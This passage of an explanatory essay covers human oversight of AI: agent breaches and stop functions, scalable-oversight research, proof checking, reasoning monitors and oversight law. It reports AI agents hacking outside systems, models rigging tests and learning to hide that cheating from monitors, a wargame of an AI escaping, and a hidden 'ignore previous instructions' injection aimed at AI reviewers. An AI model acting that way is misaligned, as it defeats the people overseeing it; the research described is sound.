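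OpenAI then took another four weeks to email a warning to a public inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in parliament, that Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search the records, about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations. Without those records, company and government might never have known, but the records didn't help anyone in June.

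Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, although the alarm evidently didn't keep the agent out.

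Kwon also promised to notify victims even before OpenAI fully understands an incident. Nine days later, his colleague Chris Lehane said the company notifies them once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, and he gave no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Victims could be notified weeks later under Lehane's standard than under Kwon's, since OpenAI spent much of August and early September trying to establish the facts.

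### Many agents, fast and connected

Speed is the most obvious reason stop functions become less effective. The harm done before a stop is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time people take to notice, decide and act. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so even if people had stopped it within a minute, about 90,000 trades would have gone through. The attack on Hugging Face was much slower, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, when fewer people are usually at work.

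Stopping every agent becomes less reliable as the number of agents grows. Suppose a company sends a stop command to 1,000 agents, and each has a 99.9% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is about 37%. One agent that keeps running may not matter if the agents do separate jobs, but it matters more if agents can pick up where others left off. This happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents based on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind.

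Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that many institutions could fail together if they depend on the same models or infrastructure. Stopping the system would then mean stopping it everywhere at once, and there may be no single organisation with the authority to do that.

Connections to outside systems mainly make a system's actions harder to undo. A company can restore its own database, but it can't take back an email it has sent or a password that a stranger has seen. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials because deleting OpenAI's copies wouldn't have shown that nobody else had copies. If other companies' agents have already placed orders or moved money because of a wrong message, each order or transfer has to be corrected separately, and some of those companies may refuse.

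An opinion article published by Mondaq argues that a human in the loop and a kill switch, both of which its author used to recommend, are impossible for the most complex and consequential agents, because people can't understand what these agents are doing in time. It proposes that other machines watch the agents and report to people in terms they can act on. Its author considers such monitors promising but thinks the wider set of tools is at least a year away, and offers experience rather than data in support. "Impossible" seems too strong, since OpenAI did eventually stop its agents and might have done so three weeks earlier if its staff had treated the June alert differently. It is harder to establish whether a monitoring machine, or the person reading its reports, really understands what an agent is doing.

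Outside authorities face an even longer delay. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. The Medicare breach took about an hour, so an inspector who visited monthly would almost certainly have missed it.

For fast, connected systems, it makes sense to rely more on controls that act early. A company can limit how many payments an agent makes per minute, start it on ten accounts before expanding to ten thousand, and hold its messages briefly before sending them. These limits sacrifice some of the agent's speed, but they give a person time to use the stop button and leave less to undo afterward.

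Stopping also has to be safe for the people who depend on the system. A hospital can switch off its triage software in seconds, but someone still has to decide which patients are treated first. If the nurses on duty are out of practice at this, the senior nurse may hesitate to stop the software even when she suspects it is wrong, and she may be right to hesitate. Regular shifts without the software would slow the department down, but they would keep the nurses in practice so that she could safely turn it off.

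## Can people oversee work they cannot check themselves?

Regular shifts without the software help a nurse check its work only because she can rank patients about as well as it can. If the software became much better than any nurse, practice would no longer be enough. When they disagreed, she would usually be wrong, and a mistake by the software would look to her like another correct answer she didn't understand.

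Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to read 10,000 pages of records and explain why infections rose last year, and the system attributes the rise to the ventilation on two wards. The doctor in charge of infection control can see that this is plausible, but a capable system's wrong answers would be plausible too. She could replace the ventilation and see whether infections fall, but that would take months, and they might fall for some other reason.

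Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that help people judge AI work too difficult or too plentiful to check unaided. Most of these methods rely on finding some part of the work that is easier to check than it was to do.

### When checking is easier than doing

It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,021, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 43 × 47 works. People can accept an answer like this from a source they don't trust, because a wrong answer fails the check no matter who supplied it.

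Many tasks offer no such shortcut. Sánchez suggested that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A programmer can easily confirm that a program gives the right result on a hundred test inputs, but not on every input. Advice on pension reform may take decades to prove right or wrong. Omissions are also hard to detect. Every sentence of the infection report could be accurate while the report left out the one record that mattered, and the doctor might have to read all 10,000 pages to find it.

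### Breaking the work into parts

One method is to divide a task until each piece is small enough for a person to check. The AI system could summarise the hospital's records 50 pages at a time, which gives 200 summaries. It would then merge these ten at a time into 20 broader summaries, and those into the report. The doctor still can't read everything, but she can trace any claim in the report back to the 50 pages it came from.

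*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained an OpenAI model this way to summarise whole books, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. The summaries were mostly sensible, but only about 5% were as good as those written by people.

Some errors arise even when every piece is done well. If the infections came from a contaminated batch of catheters used on a dozen wards, each summary might reasonably leave out a single catheter infection, and the pattern would be lost. Dividing the work also creates more chances for error. If each of the 221 steps is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is only about 11%, though many of the errors would be harmless.

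### Debate and criticism

Another method, proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), has two AI systems argue against each other. One would argue that the ventilation caused the infections and the other that the catheters did. They take turns responding to each other's claims, and the doctor decides who won. Training rewards the winner, so each system has a reason to direct her to the weakest point in the other's case, perhaps by citing a single page that shows the infections began before the ventilation failed. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

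Early experiments gave some support to this idea. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. But *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate had a clear advantage over the judge answering directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information but less ability, which is closer to overseeing a system much cleverer than its judge.

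A dishonest debater might also hide a flaw in an argument so long that its opponent can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability, an assumption that may not hold for many real questions.

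In a simpler arrangement, one AI system does the work, another lists flaws in it, and a person checks those flaws. If the critic points out that page 4,212 contradicts a date in the report, the doctor can look at the page. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. Reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human experts for 63% of the naturally occurring errors, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone. AI criticism has since become routine at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

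Work may be flawed even when a critic finds no fault with it, and it can also manipulate the critic. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and review the paper favourably. A human referee would probably have missed the text, but it wouldn't have influenced her.

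### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fares as the overseer falls further behind. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. AI models played games in which one, the overseer, tried to stop or catch another. Each model received one rating as an overseer, E_G, and another as the opponent, E_H. The overseer's chance of winning is

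$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that a model needs some minimum ability to play a game, then improves steadily as its ability grows, and eventually reaches a point where more ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses. Whether oversight gets harder depends partly on which side improves faster between those two points.

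| Game in the study by Engels and colleagues | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the killer among them by talking | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models argue | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Helps both sides, the saboteur more | 10.0% |
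| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Helps the overseer, with little effect on the AI | 9.4% |

These percentages are estimates for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. They assume the best number of links for each game. The chain succeeds only if oversight succeeds at every link.

Success generally falls further as the gap grows beyond 400 points. In Debate it levels off near 50%, the rate a judge would get by guessing, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The other games have no such floor, because random play almost never wins them. In Backdoor Code, adding a second link helps only over a middle range. Beyond that range, the saboteurs are better at the game than overseers of equal general ability, and intermediate overseers no longer help.

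The estimates come from lines fitted to the results of simple games in which the researchers had instructed the models to act maliciously. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer. Stronger models produced more faults that worked, but did not hide them better. A figure such as 10% is therefore not a forecast for real oversight, but it is a reason to doubt that a chain of overseers will be reliable just because each is only slightly less capable than the system it checks.

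Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk recurs. If each year's new model brought a 5% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half within 14 years.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

Formal proof requires much less trust in whoever did the work. Mathematicians often use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Someone first writes the claim in Lean, which leaves no room for vague wording. A person or an AI system then writes the proof as a series of steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from accepted axioms or from results already proved.

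The kernel rejects an invalid proof whether the error is an honest mistake or a deliberate trick, and neither persuasion nor persistence can change the result. An AI system can therefore make thousands of failed attempts without doing any harm, because only a valid proof passes. An ordinary written proof, by contrast, needs an expert reader. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026 and acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without one.

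Putting a proof into Lean can take enormous effort. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated. AI systems are reducing this effort. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution.

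The method also works outside mathematics if people can state exactly what they want. A company could in principle get a proof that its payment software never sends more than $10,000 without approval, and rely on that limit without reading the code. But nobody knows how to write "this invoice is genuine" as a logical statement, and the same is true of most of what the doctor wants to know about the infections.

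### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has given mathematicians a large test of this kind of oversight. On 1 August 2026 it announced solutions to ten old problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that Lean proofs covered every step of the solutions. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results in these manuscripts had a Lean proof.

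The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI missed the error before publication, and someone found it within a day. Translating the argument faithfully into Lean would have exposed the error sooner.

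People can't check the rest nearly as fast as the model produced them. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If an expert needed a week for each of the remaining 719 manuscripts, reading them would take nearly 14 years of work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release has not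 endorsed the findings.

Even a Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement is true, provided its author added no extra axioms and used no placeholder to skip a step. That statement may not be the one people care about. Suppose a hospital asks for a proof that every staff rota obeying its rules is safe, but the rules contradict each other, so no rota can obey them all. Lean would accept the proof, because a claim about every such rota is true when there are none. People therefore need to check that the formal statement matches what they want proved, just as Wiener warned that they must be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they want.

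The proof that Lean checks may also differ from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, a false proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to put this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the check had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

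Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one place, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the paper's proof, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who study the paper may be learning an argument that nobody has fully checked.

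The most careful outside check since October has been of a proof OpenAI announced on 26 October, that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the actual problem. They said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. People checked the statement and left Lean's kernel to check the steps, which is a sensible division of labour for establishing whether the result is true. It is much less useful to mathematicians who want to know why it is true.

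Another result announced that day would, if correct, overturn a basic assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reported that three specialists had agreed to examine the result, including two who helped formulate the assumption in 1999.

Reports conflict about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted the proof on 20 November. He produced it with the company's Claude model and says he doesn't yet fully understand it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that no outsider has yet confirmed that its formal statement accurately expresses the Riemann hypothesis. If it doesn't, the certificate could be valid without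 settling whether the hypothesis is true.

### Reading a model's reasoning

People can also look at how a system reached its answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. A second program, often a weaker model, can scan this text as it appears and alert someone if it contains something like a plan to fake a test result. The monitor doesn't need to be able to do the task, because a plan to cheat is often easier to recognise than its effects.

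*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a weaker model could catch an OpenAI model cheating as it learned to program. The programming model sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to do so. A weaker model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the programming model for writing down such plans, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Developers therefore have to decide whether to use the monitor's alerts in training, since doing so may make the monitor ineffective.

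Written reasoning can be incomplete even without that pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answers to questions they gave models. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. A model can easily use a small hint without writing anything down, so monitoring may work better for complicated plans that a model can carry out only by writing out the steps.

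OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its earlier models, meaning that people and their tools could tell less about what it was doing and why. An absence of alerts is therefore less reassuring, though this doesn't show that Astra behaves worse. The finding also suggests that overseers can't count on being able to read future models' reasoning, which is one reason some people want to make monitorability a condition for further development.

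### Does this only move the trust?

A sceptic could say that these methods don't keep people in control. The doctor couldn't judge the first AI system, so she relies on a second one to judge it, and she understands the second no better. If both come from the same company and were trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes. Two capable systems might also cooperate against her, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their debate experiments.

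The objection is strongest when the checker resembles the system it checks. Suppose a system gets 5% of its answers wrong. If three checkers each miss a tenth of the errors independently, one answer in 20,000 would be wrong and unnoticed. But if all the checkers miss the same third of the errors, about one answer in 60 would be, and adding more checkers of the same kind won't help. Before paying for extra checkers, a company should find out whether they fail on different cases.

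Simple checkers need less trust because people can understand them. Experts can read the code of a proof kernel, and different teams can write their own versions. The Lean project lists a public comparison of independent proof checkers among its 2026 developments. A false proof could only pass several of these checkers by exploiting a flaw they all shared. People still have to trust the checkers, but a small program with one fixed job is much safer to trust than a general-purpose model.

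The doctor can also use narrow checkers. An ordinary program could confirm that every quotation in the infection report appears in the records and that every total adds up. This wouldn't show whether the report quotes the right pages, so she would still need a critic or a debate to raise other explanations. If either suggests that the catheters are the cause, she can send a few to the laboratory before the hospital spends anything on new ventilation, so she doesn't have to decide which AI system to believe.

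## What do laws require of human decision-makers?

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, but few set a standard for how many mistakes that person has to catch. These laws exist because legislators can't assume that every bank, benefits office or army will be as careful as a doctor who checks an infection report because she wants the right answer.

### When a score is already a decision

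Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

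The rule applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by having a clerk confirm each refusal with a click and then claiming that the clerk had decided. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

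The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a less obvious way around the rule in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

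If the CJEU had accepted this, nobody would have had to explain to OQ why she was refused the loan. SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it would not have counted as the decision-maker, and the lender could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains.

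Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders act on scores. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the same score might not have counted as a decision. By this reasoning, a company that sells triage software might be making decisions about patients if nurses almost always follow the software's rankings.

It is hard to tell from a rate of agreement whether people are deferring to a machine. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have stopped thinking for themselves, but a perfect reviewer would also have agreed with the system 95% of the time if it was right that often. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to look at what the officers did when the system was wrong.

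The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the member states approved their position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

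In 2026, California similarly banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025, partly because he thought it would burden businesses that used harmless software. The ban raises the same difficulty as Article 22. If a warehouse manager receives a list of forty people to dismiss and signs it five minutes later, a person has formally made the decision, but the workers gain very little unless a court is willing to examine what she did in those five minutes.

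### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act sets rules for both the system and the person who oversees it. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Emergency patient triage also counts as high-risk, so the hospital's ranking software would be covered. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

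Article 14 mostly sets duties for the provider. Its first three paragraphs, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other safeguards are applied. The amount of oversight must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

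The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In the hospital, the nurse must be able to understand what the software can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning. She must be able to interpret its rankings correctly and remain aware that she may rely on them too much. She must also be able to ignore, override or reverse a ranking, and to bring the software to a stop in a safe state.

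These abilities meet two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The nurse has causal power because she can override and stop the software, and epistemic access because she understands its limits. The requirement to "remain aware" of automation bias is a much weaker safeguard, since clinicians have followed bad AI advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable.

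Article 14 does not mention tiredness or pressure from managers. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that the Act only partly supports fair decisions, in part because it has no rules on how long a person should spend overseeing a system. The paper also criticises the Act for having no provisions on how organisations should manage oversight.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but otherwise leaves it free to organise its staff.

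| Stage | Provider, such as the software company | Deployer, such as the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Design the system so that people can oversee it, and build in or specify the oversight measures | Assign suitable overseers, and tell affected staff and their representatives |
| During use | Have supplied the means to understand, override and stop the system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them |
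| When something goes wrong | Receive the deployer's reports | Suspend a system that may present a risk, and report serious incidents at once |
| Afterwards | Have built a system that records events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Corrêa and colleagues count this division of duties among the Act's weaknesses. The software company decides what the nurse sees, while the hospital decides how many patients she watches. The company may assume that she will have time to open each patient's notes, and the hospital may assume that the screen shows her everything important. Each can show that it did its own part even if both assumptions are wrong.

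Checking compliance will also be difficult. An inspector can confirm in an hour that the software has a stop button and that the nurse has a training certificate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* addresses the harder problem of testing what the Act requires. Testing whether the nurse notices bad rankings requires showing her some and counting how many she catches, and the result may not hold at another hospital or on a busier night.

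### Two people for a face match

The Act has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

The second person adds most if the two judge independently. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person review the first one's decision and having both decide at the same time without seeing each other's answers. The word "separately" in the Act suggests the latter, though the preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two.

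The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law classes it as disproportionate. A false match in these settings can get someone arrested or deported, so the exception could remove the second reviewer where people most need one.

Police do face other limits when they use such software to search recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person. They normally need authorisation from a court or other independent authority within 48 hours, unless they are initially identifying a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. They also may not rely on the match alone to make a decision that legally harms someone.

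### Later dates, and systems that escape them

Most of these high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for the deployer's duties.

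The Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. That is a fair reason for some delay, since a hospital can't easily meet a standard that hasn't been written. The amendments kept the wording of Article 14 but weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support their learning. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

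How the law treats older systems may matter more than the delay. If a private hospital starts using triage software in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company with a weak product therefore has a reason to sell as many copies as possible before December 2027.

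### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. Before then, the country's benefits agency compared claimants' reported income with their tax records, and staff looked into discrepancies, sometimes by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, software took over most of this work. It sent letters asking people to explain the discrepancies, and if they didn't supply the evidence, it often calculated a debt from their average income.

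The averaging was wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses his job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaged over the 26 fortnights of the Australian tax year, his income is A$1,000 a fortnight. He correctly reports no income while on benefits, but the software would treat him as if he had hidden A$1,000 every fortnight. To clear himself, he might have to find payslips from years earlier.

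In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

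The commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. An official who called the man's employer would have learned when he stopped working. But the EDPS adds that staff formally responsible for reviewing debt notices often processed them without checking them properly, because managers set volume targets.

A conscientious reviewer could not have made the scheme lawful either, because the averaging rule produced unlawful debts even when applied perfectly. Besides putting people back into the process, the commission therefore recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules. It also recommended a public body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

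### Does requiring a human make bad systems easier to defend?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. They all rely on people to catch the software's mistakes, and Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't do this reliably.

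He thinks such policies are harmful as well as ineffective, because they make flawed software look safe. Suppose a benefits agency knows that a program would wrongly cut off 5% of claimants. Nobody would want to defend that in public. If the agency promises that an official will review every case, the program sounds acceptable. But if the official catches only a fifth of the errors, 4% of claimants will still wrongly lose their benefits, and the agency can blame her for missing those errors.

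Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence, and the agency could use the system only if they approved. Before anyone lost a benefit, the agency in the example would have to test its officials on old cases and would discover that they missed four out of five errors.

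The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of the official who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", a term she set out in a 2019 article. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

One example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself when it struck her as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

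Vasquez was partly to blame. But Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, and it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also given her a job that few people can do well for hours. American accident investigators criticised the company for not doing enough to keep its drivers attentive.

The AI Act could create similar situations. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider could protect itself by writing instructions so demanding that no nurse on a busy shift could follow them all.

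### Replies to Green

One reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, and Corrêa and colleagues give two. An AI system can't be held liable, so somebody has to answer for what it does. People can also respond to circumstances a system doesn't account for, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is looking after younger siblings and gives him more time.

The second reason is a good one if the teacher has time to talk to the student and the freedom to act on what she learns. The first is a weaker reason for having an overseer. A law can hold a hospital's directors responsible for its software without requiring a nurse to oversee it, and this would be fairer if the directors, not the nurse, chose the software.

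The AI Act requires more than human oversight. Providers must meet requirements on accuracy, data and robustness before they sell high-risk systems, and Article 14 is meant to deal especially with the risks that remain. This partly achieves what Green wants. But for most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance, so the public cannot review the evidence.

Requiring proof before deployment has its own limits. A test on last year's patients can't show how software will rank people during an outbreak of a new disease, when an overseer might be the first to notice bad rankings. Preparing the evidence also delays a system that may be better than the existing one. Green's test should therefore compare the software with what officials do now, since they make mistakes too.

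The EDPS accepts much of the criticism but thinks oversight can work under the right conditions. It adopts the four conditions set by Sterz and colleagues and says employers can meet them by allowing enough time for each review, training staff on real examples of the system's failures, and making sure that nobody suffers for overruling the system. It also says outside auditors should examine the overseers' performance as well as the software's.

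Fitting intentions may be the hardest of the four conditions to secure, because an overseer who shares her employer's priorities is unlikely to correct a system built to serve them. The EDPS describes a European Commission study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. Those who received recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

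For this reason, the EDPS also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into human oversight. Organisations would give written reasons for using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, spread decisions among several of them and let affected people go to court. They would also test their human oversight and publish the results. Publishing them would answer much of Green's objection, because an agency that promised its staff would catch errors would have to show how many they do catch. However, the EDPS's paper is non-binding guidance.

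### Control over weapons

Armies face the same difficulty, but they have less time and their mistakes are deadlier. In April 2013, as campaigners were starting to call for a ban on "killer robots", the British organisation Article 36 argued that people must keep meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group is named after a treaty provision that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In later papers, it wrote that control requires predictable technology and someone who is accountable. Users must also have accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and be able to intervene in time.

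The United States uses different wording. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search an area for two hours and destroy any enemy radar it finds. She might satisfy the American standard by choosing the area, the time limit and the kind of target, even if no one approves the individual strikes. Article 36's test would be whether she understands enough about each attack that could follow. A decision made two hours earlier may not be enough if a hospital's generator might be parked next to a radar.

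American officials have argued that what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and that more manual control doesn't always mean less harm. A missile that recognises a tank may kill fewer bystanders than a person firing an unguided shell. That is a reasonable point, but "meaningful" and "appropriate" are both vague, and "appropriate" can be stretched to fit almost any weapon an army wants.

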